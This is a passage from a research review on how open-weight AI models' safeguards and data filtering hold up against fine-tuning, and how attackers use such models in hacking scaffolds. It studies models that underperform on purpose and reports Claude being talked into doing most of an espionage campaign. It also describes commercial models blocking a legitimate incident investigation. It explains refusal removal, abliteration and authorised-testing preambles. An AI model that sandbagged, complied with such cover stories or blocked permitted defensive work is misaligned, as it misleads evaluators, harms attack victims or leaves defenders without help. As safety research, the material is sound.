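| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | about 2% | about 88% |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | about 3% | about 85% |

Fine-tuning with at most 128 examples and 16 training steps showed that circuit breaking had left knowledge in the model, even though tests using only prompts would have suggested that nearly all of it was gone. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. TAR limited the best tampering attack to 36%, but it damaged the model so badly that the model struggled to write fluently.

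Che and colleagues saved 65 models at several stages of unlearning. On 64 of them, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much of the lost capability as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then tried a private prompt attack, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning can therefore give a cautious estimate of what new prompts might bring out, even for a closed model. All the models came from the same starting model, so the pattern may not hold for others.

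Part of the rise in these scores may not reflect knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always choosing the longest answer, so a model could gain many points by relearning tricks for multiple-choice tests. Choosing the longest answer can't alone explain scores of 57% to 71%.

Researchers also can't easily tell whether fine-tuning recovered the old knowledge or taught it again, because some of the training text was about biology. O'Brien and colleagues helped settle this by fine-tuning models on general text unrelated to biology. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, and since the new text contained no relevant facts, the models must have kept the knowledge all along.

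### Keeping a subject out of pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that had never learned about biological threats. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on unfiltered text, and removed documents related to biological threats before training the others.

The researchers' strictest filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list. This eliminated 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A more selective version used a small language model to review the flagged documents in the final stage, and removed only 4.96% of them. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training. The filters removed a lot of harmless scientific text, but the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects among the models trained on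 the filtered data.

To rule out test-taking tricks, the researchers used 868 questions that other models couldn't answer from the options alone. In a second test, they measured the probability the model assigned to each option without presenting the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second test.

The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the subject filtered out of their training data. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on general text, which had undone circuit breaking, did not raise the filtered models' scores.

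This resistance may not hold against a group with more money and better data. Three hundred million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' pretraining data, and each attack took about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run 100 steps can easily run thousands more. They expect good training data to be the main obstacle, since the makers of WMDP reported spending over $200,000 on their datasets and questions.

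The filtered models could still use text they were given, and did well on 1,000 questions about biology papers when they could read the abstracts. Models with circuit breaking answered poorly even with the abstracts, so the two defences protect against different things. But no model withstood fine-tuning combined with access to the text, even with both defences. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a search tool could also look up the information without the model.

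The models were also small and weak for their size. The researchers stopped training them soon after the unfiltered version passed 50% on WMDP-Bio, and tested them only on question answering. A larger model might learn more from the few relevant documents that a filter misses, or infer missing facts from related science.

Evidence from other models is mixed. Casper and colleagues conclude that the effects of filtering training data seem to last when the filtering covers a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets a niche topic or a simple tendency such as writing toxic text. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) found that gpt-oss was about as good at biology as expected from a comparison with o4-mini, even though only gpt-oss's training data had been filtered to reduce biology text. Developers rarely publish how much they filtered,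 so it is hard to say why the results differ.

### Restoring data to biological models

Some biological models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and their developers can leave whole groups of organisms out of the training data. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA and RNA, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes tests of the 7-billion-parameter version before and after fine-tuning on data from such viruses.

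These tests look for the ability in both the model's output and its internal representations. Researchers read the representations with a probe, a small predictor that they train on the model's internal values. If the probe does well where the output does badly, the model contains useful information that a test that scores only the output would miss.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) fine-tunes filtered models on viral data and compares them with an unfiltered model of the same size, which serves as a known target for recovery. It reports how much compute it takes to undo the filter, as well as the scores before and after. In one variant, the researchers leave a whole family of viruses out of the fine-tuning data, which helps to show how far recovery depends on that family.

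### Moonshot's filtered model

Moonshot AI, a commercial developer, has since reported a similar comparison for cybersecurity. It announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, on 24 October 2026, according to Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026). The company said it had removed cyber-related material from the training data and reinforcement learning tasks but kept general coding skills.

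K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software weaknesses, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%. The Indian Express reported that nobody had independently verified the results. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November, which would let outsiders run their own tests.

If the figures are right, the measures doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the filtered model, K3.1 Pro, still outperformed its predecessor, which Moonshot had already released. The comparison also can't separate the effect of filtering the training data from the effect of changing the reinforcement learning.

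A bigger gap is that the published figures describe only what the model can do as released. Someone with the weights could try to train the missing skills back in, and the success of O'Brien and colleagues' filter doesn't show that this would be difficult. They removed factual knowledge from a fairly separate field, whereas hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, which Moonshot deliberately kept. Casper and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without also limiting defensive work. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* describes the same commercial problem, that the strong coding skills customers want can also help attackers.

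Moonshot could learn more by giving both versions the same further training. If the 9.5-point gap closed after a few hours, the measures would add little protection once the weights were public. A gap that remained after a long and well-funded attempt to close it would be much better evidence that the measures work.

### How far the results apply to ordinary models

Most models that underperform have not been trained to hide a capability until given a password. A developer may instead have used a poor prompt, cut off answers too early or never trained the model for the task. Artificial hiding could be easier or harder to undo than these ordinary failures.

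Capabilities that researchers lock on purpose are probably easier to recover than other hidden capabilities. Greenblatt and colleagues gave their models extensive practice at the hidden task, which may have made the good answers unusually easy to recover. They also added the lock after pretraining, through fine-tuning, which often makes only shallow changes. To test whether this mattered, they trained tiny models from scratch to apply chains of simple functions, and locked some of them from the start. Unlocking those took two to four times as many examples as unlocking models locked later, though the number was still small.

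The locks could also be fragile. Training a locked model on the weak model's answers slightly improved its performance on two of the four main tasks, which suggests that almost any further training can weaken a lock. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of models that deliberately underperform on tests, warns that hidden capabilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from models that underperform because of goals that emerged in training or because of their own reasoning. The study reports that training successfully elicited hidden capabilities, but both of its underperforming models came from the same Llama model.

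In other cases, artificially hidden capabilities are probably harder to recover than those missed through poor testing. Ordinary models aren't trained to ignore helpful examples or to fail without a secret phrase, so a better prompt or a longer answer limit may be enough. Circuit breaking makes hidden capabilities even harder to recover. A method that fails on such a model could work well on one that its developer tested badly.

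Locked models are therefore most useful for checking the evaluators' methods. If an evaluation team can't recover an ability that someone has planted in a model, its failure to find a dangerous ability in an ordinary model is weak evidence that the model lacks one. A team that passes this check could still miss an ability that is harder to recover than the planted one.

The password score measures what the model can do with the right prompt, but Greenblatt and colleagues point out that tools, scaffolds and long training runs could add abilities beyond that. So even if a method recovers 100% of a hidden ability, the model's effective capability could be well above the measured score.

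## Developers' worst-case fine-tuning before release

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can retrain the model to be as dangerous as possible and measure how dangerous it becomes. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b in 2025 and called the method malicious fine-tuning (MFT). OpenAI's paper on the tests, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, says that the makers of earlier open-weight models such as Gemma and Llama 3 had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the models refused unsafe requests. OpenAI considers that approach seriously flawed because an attacker can train the refusals away and then train the model for harm.

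### The attacker and the danger line

OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical skill, good reinforcement learning software, the ability to collect training examples in a dangerous field, and a seven-figure dollar computing budget. This attacker could retrain gpt-oss extensively but could not build a model of the same quality from scratch.

The budget does not fit that last assumption well. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. At the $2 per hour that DeepSeek assumed for R1, that would cost $4.2 million. An attacker near the top of the seven-figure range could pay for the whole run, though not for the staff, data and failed experiments behind it. This attacker mainly lacks expertise rather than compute. Even $1 million would buy 500,000 GPU-hours, compared with the 8 that Wei and colleagues allowed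 in their study of security agents.

OpenAI's researchers acted as the attackers, using the same reinforcement-learning software that the company uses for its reasoning models, a setup few outsiders could match. But the researchers describe their training data as fairly small and incomplete, and their scaffolds as basic.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model reaches the "High" level if it can give a beginner meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what the beginner could get elsewhere. The MFT study left out self-improvement. OpenAI thought gpt-oss was far below High in self-improvement, and that a little more fine-tuning was unlikely to change this because OpenAI had already trained it on many software and research tasks.

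OpenAI mainly compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below High in both tested domains. If the retrained gpt-oss scored lower than o3, OpenAI could argue that it was below High too. The margin for error was small in biology, since OpenAI had recently begun treating another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High.

### Biology scores before and after

For biology, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make the model stop refusing, search the web more effectively while it reasoned, and answer expert questions. OpenAI also trained the model to find mistakes in laboratory procedures, the task where early tests had shown the largest gap between the model and human experts.

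The table covers OpenAI's four main tests. The threat questions require long written answers about stages in creating a biological threat. The practical-knowledge test has multiple-choice questions about things that people usually learn only by working in a field. In ProtocolQA, the model has to fix an error in a published laboratory procedure. TroubleshootingBench has the same task, but uses procedures that scientists wrote down from their own work and that aren't available online. Each column from "Refusals removed" to "Biology training added" also includes the changes in the columns before it. All scores are percentages.

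| Test | As released | Refusals removed | Browsing added | Biology training added | o3 | Best other open model | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat questions | 0.0 | 62.5 | 66.9 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 76.8 (Qwen3 Thinking) | about 20 |
| Practical knowledge | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) | 80 |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 22.5 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 23.8 (DeepSeek R1-0528) | 54 |
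| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 18.4 (DeepSeek R1-0528) | 36.4 |

OpenAI published the model scores as charts. The values here come from a summary of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that appears to be machine-written, so they may contain small errors. They fit OpenAI's written description of the results except on the practical knowledge test, where the retrained gpt-oss is one point above o3 in the paper but about one point below it in the summary. OpenAI's model card also lists o3 as the best model on that test.

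On the threat questions, the score rose from 0 to 71.5. Ending the refusals accounted for 62.5 of those points, browsing for 4.4, and the biology training for 4.6. On practical knowledge, where refusals were not a problem, browsing added 8.4 points and the biology training only 0.3.

Scores on the two laboratory tests hardly changed, and chance could explain the small gains. The ProtocolQA score fell by 4 points when OpenAI removed the refusals, then rose to 1.7 points above the released model's with browsing and training. Training accounted for 2.6 points of that rise, or about three of the test's 108 questions. On TroubleshootingBench, the whole process added 2.7 points, or between one and two of the 52 questions.

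The gain credited to each step depends partly on the order of the steps. If OpenAI had added browsing while the model was still refusing to answer the threat questions, browsing would have seemed to add nothing on them. But OpenAI attributes most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding browsing, and an attacker can do both easily. The UK AI Security Institute found that a few dozen examples can undo a model's refusals, and gpt-oss could already use a browser when OpenAI released it. The biology training, which required expert data and OpenAI's software, added less than 5 points on every test.

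Extra computation did not help much either. A majority vote over many answers did not raise the practical-knowledge score.

### Comparisons with o3, experts and other open models

The retrained model scored 11 points below o3 on ProtocolQA and 6.5 points below it on TroubleshootingBench, and below the experts on both. OpenAI's conclusion that the model stayed below High depends heavily on these two tests, because the other two gave much less reason to doubt the model's ability. Once it stopped refusing, gpt-oss scored about three times as high as the expert baseline on the threat questions. On practical knowledge, it scored below the 80% obtained by taking the experts' most common answers, but even the released version scored above the 80th-percentile expert's 63%.

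gpt-oss is also less useful in a laboratory because it can read only text, so it can't examine a photograph of a failed experiment. Someone could get around this by having a second model describe the picture, but OpenAI's tests did not cover that workaround.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran further tests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that in four of them, the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. OpenAI's model card, however, says SecureBio found the model less reliable and thorough than o3, but that assessment also included design tasks and manual testing. The four tests support OpenAI's argument less strongly than the laboratory tests do, because a model equal to o3 would be close to the High threshold.

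OpenAI also tested whether gpt-oss would be more dangerous than existing open-weight models. It ran DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking without browsing or retraining, and used prompts to get around their refusals. A fair comparison therefore uses gpt-oss with its refusals removed but no browser. That version trailed the best of the three by 14.3 points on the threat questions, 7.6 on practical knowledge and 1.3 on ProtocolQA, and led by 5.3 on TroubleshootingBench. With browsing and biology training, gpt-oss led on three of the four tests, but an attacker could have improved the other models in the same way.

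OpenAI acknowledges that it probably underestimated rival models, which makes gpt-oss look like a larger step than it was. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking also came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis, and OpenAI then found them competitive with the retrained gpt-oss. The same model that would have noticeably raised the open-weight frontier in early July might therefore have added little a few weeks later.

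In the 2025 version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI says that the results contributed to its decision to publish the weights. The abstract of the 2026 version, which appeared at the ICLR conference, concludes instead that the net new harm from the release is limited.

### What the comparison with o4-mini tested

OpenAI tried to limit what gpt-oss knew about biology by removing hazardous documents from the pretraining data with filters built for GPT-4o, and by cutting several biology datasets by about half. An attacker might hope to gain a lot by training the model on that material.

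To estimate how much the cuts to the model's biology data had weakened it, OpenAI compared it with o4-mini, a closed model with similar scores on general reasoning tests but without the same cuts. OpenAI gave both models the same training to stop them refusing requests. If the cuts had worked, o4-mini should have done better in biology, but the two models scored about the same.

OpenAI infers that an attacker probably can't make quick gains by pretraining gpt-oss on more biology. That may be right for ordinary biology text, since halving a dataset still leaves the model with plenty to learn from. The result is weaker evidence about the hazardous documents that were filtered out, because the filters came from GPT-4o and OpenAI may have used them for o4-mini too. If so, the comparison could not show the filters' effect. O'Brien and colleagues removed a subject much more thoroughly and saw a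 large effect. OpenAI never tried adding the documents back, and lists this among the reasons its study may have missed some of the model's potential.

### Cybersecurity

For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks from high-school competitions, university competitions and a set without a difficulty rating. The model had a command-line environment with standard security tools and a web browser, and OpenAI blocked websites that contained solutions. OpenAI used the public Cybench tasks to decide when to stop training and saved a set of professional-level tasks for the final test.

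The retrained model scored slightly higher than the original on the professional tasks, but the difference was within the margin of error. It scored 3 points lower than o3. These scores are pass@12, which counts a task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds.

OpenAI also tested the models on five simulated networks, where they had to carry out a chain of steps to reach a goal. It rated four of the networks easy and one medium, and expected a security professional to be able to complete all five. Without hints, every model scored zero. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that models had some success when OpenAI gave them a rough plan, but OpenAI's model card reports that no model solved any network even with hints. The paper's results are for a near-final version of gpt-oss and the model card's are for the released version, which may explain the conflict.

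A score of zero doesn't rule out success by an attacker who can keep trying, because OpenAI ran 30 trials per test. A model that succeeded on 2% of its attempts at one network would have a 55% chance of failing all 30 (0.98³⁰), but would almost certainly succeed at least once in 367 attempts. A model with a 2% success rate on all five networks would be unlikely to fail every trial, but OpenAI's model could easily have had that rate on one of them.

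OpenAI gives several reasons why training helped so little in cybersecurity. In biology, most of the gain came from browsing and from the model no longer refusing requests. In cybersecurity, gpt-oss had never refused the tasks, so removing refusals could not raise its score. The retrained model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%.

Most of the model's failures came from wasting time on slow commands, misunderstanding time limits, making mistakes when calling tools, and abandoning promising approaches too early. These failures had little to do with security knowledge. OpenAI was not surprised that a few hundred security tasks didn't fix these habits, because it had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent.

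The researchers then tried other methods, none of which added more than four points or brought gpt-oss up to o3's level. They fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful solutions from an early version of o3, and on the same solutions after gpt-oss had reworded them. In a separate test, they had the model propose several actions at each step and choose the best one.

Repeating the attempts many more times would eventually help. To estimate how many an attacker would need, OpenAI fitted this curve to its results:

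pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*))

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and *α* reflects how much later attempts repeat earlier failures. If *α* is 1, attempts are independent. If it is 0.5, 100 attempts are equivalent to only 10 independent ones. OpenAI estimated from the fitted curve that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional set.

OpenAI thinks a well-funded attacker could make that many attempts when searching open-source code for weaknesses, but that needing so many would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. By the same formula, solving half the tasks would take far fewer attempts, at most 184, or about 92 if *α* were 0.5. These numbers are rough, because the main CTF tests used 16 runs per task and the estimate probably extends the curve well beyond the data.

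### Why Wei and colleagues found a larger gain

Wei and colleagues reported that a security agent built on an open-weight model improved by more than 40% for less than $36 of computing. OpenAI assumed a budget at least 25,000 times as large and found almost no improvement.

Much of the difference comes from how the two studies counted attempts. Most of Wei and colleagues' gain came from comparing several attempts with one. OpenAI gave gpt-oss 12 attempts both before and after training, so the model's starting score already included most of the benefit of repeated attempts. Wei and colleagues' gain would also nearly disappear if it were measured this way.

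OpenAI's study also used much harder tasks. OpenAI had stopped reporting results on high-school competition tasks, like those in Wei and colleagues' main test, because they were too easy to be very informative about security risks.

The starting models also differed. Wei and colleagues used a programming model from 2024, while OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss at length with reinforcement learning on reasoning and tool use. OpenAI had therefore made many of the easy improvements before the study began.

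On retraining itself, the studies mostly agree. In both, fine-tuning a model on successful runs added little or nothing.

OpenAI's study leaves the most room for doubt about scaffolds. Wei and colleagues got their largest one-attempt gain by rewriting the agent's workflow, and Singer and colleagues' Incalmo system helped a closed model far more. OpenAI used simple scaffolds and cites Incalmo as a reason its results may be too low. A better scaffold might prevent many of the failures OpenAI saw, such as losing track of time and mishandling tools. The score of zero on the simulated networks therefore applies to gpt-oss with a terminal and a browser, and could rise without further training.

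### METR's review

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method before the release of gpt-oss (METR, 2025). It saw an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and records of tests on o4-mini, the model on which OpenAI had first tried malicious fine-tuning (MFT). OpenAI then took the reviewers' comments into account when it ran the gpt-oss experiments.

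OpenAI asked METR only for recommendations that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed one reference to differences between the paper's draft and published versions.

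METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. In two of these, it asked OpenAI to check the ProtocolQA test more carefully and to train the model on similar material. METR reasoned that o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, so the ProtocolQA result could determine whether a model counted as High. OpenAI did both and found that an earlier version of the test had overestimated performance.

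METR also asked for a clearer description of the attacker, results with more computation per question, and figures that separate refusals from lack of ability. METR considers those requests met, though the published paper includes the computation plots for only one evaluation.

The sixth urgent recommendation was to publish clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement based on test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. When METR raised the issue again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or explain how it had set them. gpt-oss scored below the experts on ProtocolQA, but readers can't tell what score would have led OpenAI to a different conclusion, or how many expert baselines a model may beat before it counts as High.

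METR and OpenAI also seem to count the adopted recommendations differently. According to METR, OpenAI indicated in the model card that it had adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations. METR's own table shows eight: five of seven on elicitation, two of six on extra tests and one of three on other information, but not the single recommendation on safeguards. The difference is probably the recommendation about criteria, which OpenAI lists as implemented and METR counts as only partly addressed. According to the model card, OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all the outside reviewers, who also included SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. Those 11 include nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked urgent.

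METR points out that the assumptions about the attacker omit an important case. A biology start-up with more money than the assumed attacker might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publish the new weights. Someone else could then build on them without paying for that work. OpenAI treated this case as out of scope. Companies do publish such derivatives, as Baichuan did when it turned Qwen2.5 32B into a medical model. An attacker with a limited budget may therefore start from a model that has already received more training than the attacker could afford.

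### Whether the estimate has held

Some of OpenAI's assumptions soon became outdated. NVIDIA claimed that the cost of running gpt-oss fell fivefold within two months. If so, 367 attempts would then have cost about as much as 73 had at release. Better teachers are also available than OpenAI's, which predated o3. Kaunismaa and colleagues later found that gains from fine-tuning in a hazardous domain grow with the teacher's capability.

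OpenAI's estimate already allowed 12 attempts per security task and used gpt-oss-120b's highest reasoning setting, so the gains that Yang and colleagues later got by giving the model extra attempts don't contradict it.

OpenAI has also published its own derivative of gpt-oss, called gpt-oss-safeguard, which checks whether content breaks a policy that the user supplies. OpenAI compared its safety with that of the original gpt-oss models. But OpenAI made it to classify content, so its results would be weak evidence of how capable someone could make gpt-oss at biology or hacking.

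The direct way to check the estimate would be to run OpenAI's biology and security tests on the strongest gpt-oss derivatives, with current scaffolds. Outsiders can do only part of this, because OpenAI has kept the retrained weights private and some of its test questions are unpublished. If nobody had built a dangerous derivative of gpt-oss, that would be weak evidence for the estimate, because attackers now have better models to start from, such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

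DeepSeek has described tests without server guardrails, and Moonshot has described a comparison of K3.1 Pro with a less filtered version. Neither, on its own, involves training a model for harm and then testing it again, as OpenAI did.

A developer copying OpenAI's method would have to reconsider its assumptions about the attacker. A seven-figure budget that pays for a great deal of retraining on gpt-oss-120b would probably pay for much less on Kimi K3, which is more than 20 times as large.

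## Evidence from actual use of modified models

In OpenAI's tests, its researchers played the attacker and scored the same model before and after retraining. Nobody has such a comparison for real attackers. The public learns about them from security companies and journalists, often because an attacker left a server unprotected. In the best-documented hacking cases of 2026, the attackers put an open-weight model in a better scaffold and wrote instructions meant to stop it from refusing. They apparently did not change the model's weights.

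### Changes to the weights

The most established harmful use of retrained weights involves image generation. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also cite language models fine-tuned for malicious tasks.

There is little evidence on how much those language models gained. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMs Fall Short in Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation* describes a July 2025 study in which the security company Forescout tested 50 models on finding and exploiting software weaknesses. All 16 open models from Hugging Face did badly. Underground models such as WormGPT, which sellers had adapted from public models, did better but were unstable and awkward to use. Ordinary commercial models did best. Fine-tuning may explain the underground models' lead over the open ones, but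 so could stronger starting models or fewer refusals.

Copies that no longer refuse requests are much easier to find. Their makers use abliteration, which suppresses refusals without teaching the model anything new. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, a search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face returns more than 8,000 models. As in OpenAI's biology tests, abliteration helps mainly with questions that the original model refused to answer. Attackers may not need a modified copy. The security company Mindgard got past the refusals of Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 within a week by interfering with its system instructions.

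### Open models in attack programs

Security professionals use penetration-testing programs to attack a client's systems with permission and report the weaknesses. Several free ones now act as scaffolds for language models, and criminals and spies have adopted them.

An early campaign with this kind of automation used a closed model. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group, probably sponsored by the Chinese state, that had built an attack scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese cyber spies used Claude AI to automate 90% of their attack* (2025), Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work against about 30 organisations, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. The group got Claude to cooperate by claiming that the work was defensive testing.

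A hacker who used DeepSeek had less success. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the hacker's logs on an exposed file server. Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) reports that the model ran in a scaffold called Hermes Agent, chose its own targets and downloaded published attack code. In one session it identified 84 servers, found one that looked vulnerable, and failed to break into it. None of its autonomous attacks worked. The hacker also attacked more than 460 systems by hand and succeeded three times.

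Cairn, another free scaffold, produced better results. At each step, the model reviews what it has confirmed so far and chooses one action, and Cairn records the result. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) describes 25 operations in which attackers with probable links to China used Cairn in August and September 2026. They gained access to or took data from 10 of at least 19 organisations. They used GLM-5.2 for 13 operations, DeepSeek V4 Flash for eight and DeepSeek V4 Pro for four, and seem to have switched to Pro when Flash failed against a target.

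These attackers had added a preamble to Cairn claiming that every job was authorised testing. At most, this stopped the models from refusing, and they might have complied without it. In later tests, the newer GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks that the security company Irregular gave it, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The attackers had also added a pack of exploitation skills that the public version of Cairn lacks. This probably added capability, as expert-made tools did in the Incalmo experiments. But there is no record of the same attacks without the pack, so nobody knows how many of the ten breaches depended on it. People also helped in other ways, such as by giving the agent shared passwords for one target in advance.

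The largest Cairn campaign became known in October, when Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge found copies of the program that users had left exposed to the internet. Reuters, in a report carried by NDTV as *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, identified the victims itself, and a few, including the appliance maker SharkNinja, confirmed that they had been attacked. A successful intrusion typically took about 23 hours. Fagerland estimated that the campaign cost $5,000 in total, or about $50 per successful intrusion.

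| Campaign | Models | Targets | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, detected September 2025 | Claude | about 30 organisations | a few |
| Hermes Agent, reported August 2026 | DeepSeek | 84 servers identified in one session | none |
| Cairn, August and September 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 | at least 19 organisations | 10 |
| Cairn, from 25 September 2026 | apparently DeepSeek and Claude Code | more than 1,200 websites | more than 100 companies |

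The success rates aren't directly comparable because the attackers chose different targets and spent different amounts of time on them. The last campaign also seems to have used both an open model and a closed one, so its results can't be attributed to DeepSeek alone.

Attackers do seem to benefit from making many cheap attempts, one of the gains found in experiments. In the Cairn campaign against 19 organisations, attackers mostly exploited familiar weaknesses such as poor passwords and old, unpatched flaws. Unit 42 concluded that AI had increased the number of attacks but not their complexity. Fagerland was more impressed. In one intrusion he watched, the agents found a subtle weakness in a control panel after hours of trial and error, though Claude may have done that part of the work.

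Real targets also tolerate more failed attempts than one might expect from Wei and colleagues' distinction between targets that reset and targets that remember. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) describes a group that made more than 151,000 failed sign-ins in one campaign, at up to 2,900 a minute. The group still gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target.

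That group used ARTEX, a scaffold that appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. Its code disappeared from the site in October, but others had already copied it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* reports that researchers found more than 130 variants the following month. Developers therefore cannot recall a published scaffold, just as they cannot recall published weights. Microsoft says ARTEX adds no new attack techniques, but the Cloud Security Alliance says it has let criminals with few resources carry out complex attacks.

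Attacks with ARTEX are not necessarily evidence about open-weight models. @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖”* explains that users can connect it to leading closed models, open-weight models or abliterated copies. Kiến Thức's *Hacker dùng AI miễn phí nhắm vào ngân hàng Đông Nam Á* reports CrowdStrike's finding that attackers combined it with Claude, a closed model, in one campaign against South Korean financial institutions.

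Cost also limits which open models attackers use. In The Straits Times' *China's hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*, the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 said that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. It said they favoured DeepSeek because it was cheap and had weak safeguards. TeamT5 had not yet recorded an attack using the more capable Kimi K3, which it believed was too expensive for hackers to run.

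### Why most reported cases involve closed models

In September 2026, *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, an article from the British security think tank RUSI, observed that most documented criminal activity so far had used closed models. It cites threat reports from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, which run closed models on their own servers and can inspect how customers use them. Anthropic, for instance, used the number and timing of requests to estimate how much of the 2025 campaign Claude had carried out by itself. Nobody can inspect the use of models on private computers in the same way, so closed models would make up most documented cases even if criminals used both kinds equally often.

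Criminals may also prefer closed models because those are more capable, and the people behind the 2025 campaign got past Claude's safeguards with a false story. RUSI expects the balance to shift toward open models as they improve, and wants the UK to clarify its investigatory powers before criminal use of open models becomes routine. Two months after RUSI's article, Unit 42 reported on the 25 Cairn operations, all of which used open models.

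### Open models in defence

The best-documented defensive case began with an intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026. The company wanted to use AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. It first tried commercial models, which Fortune (2026) reports were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this approach reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days, and no stolen passwords or attack data left the company's systems.

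Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has a commercial interest in this account. But OpenAI, whose closed models had carried out the attack, confirms that Hugging Face had begun investigating with open models before the two companies made contact. The open model helped because it would do the work and could run privately. Hugging Face mentions no retraining, and there is no comparison with what Opus would have achieved if it had complied.

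Other reports of defensive use offer weaker evidence. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, claimed Kimi K3 fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused. Sacks was arguing against limits on open models at the time, and the article includes no independent confirmation of his claim.

### The disclosures of October 2026

Between 16 and 23 October, researchers and software makers disclosed so many serious weaknesses that some people called the month "Black October". The most alarming, PHP2Shell, was a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. According to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, PHP's maintainers had known of the problem but hadn't considered it urgent. Researchers turned it into a working attack with the help of AI.

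The evidence mostly suggests that these flaws were found with closed models. Sundararajan reports in *Black October* that the security firm Calif found the PHP flaws with OpenAI's models, while Google's security company Wiz used in-house ones. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws that month, many of which researchers had apparently found with Claude, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”*. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes one incident that required no AI, in which a company that issues security certificates for websites had generated eight secret keys so badly that one of them was the number 4.

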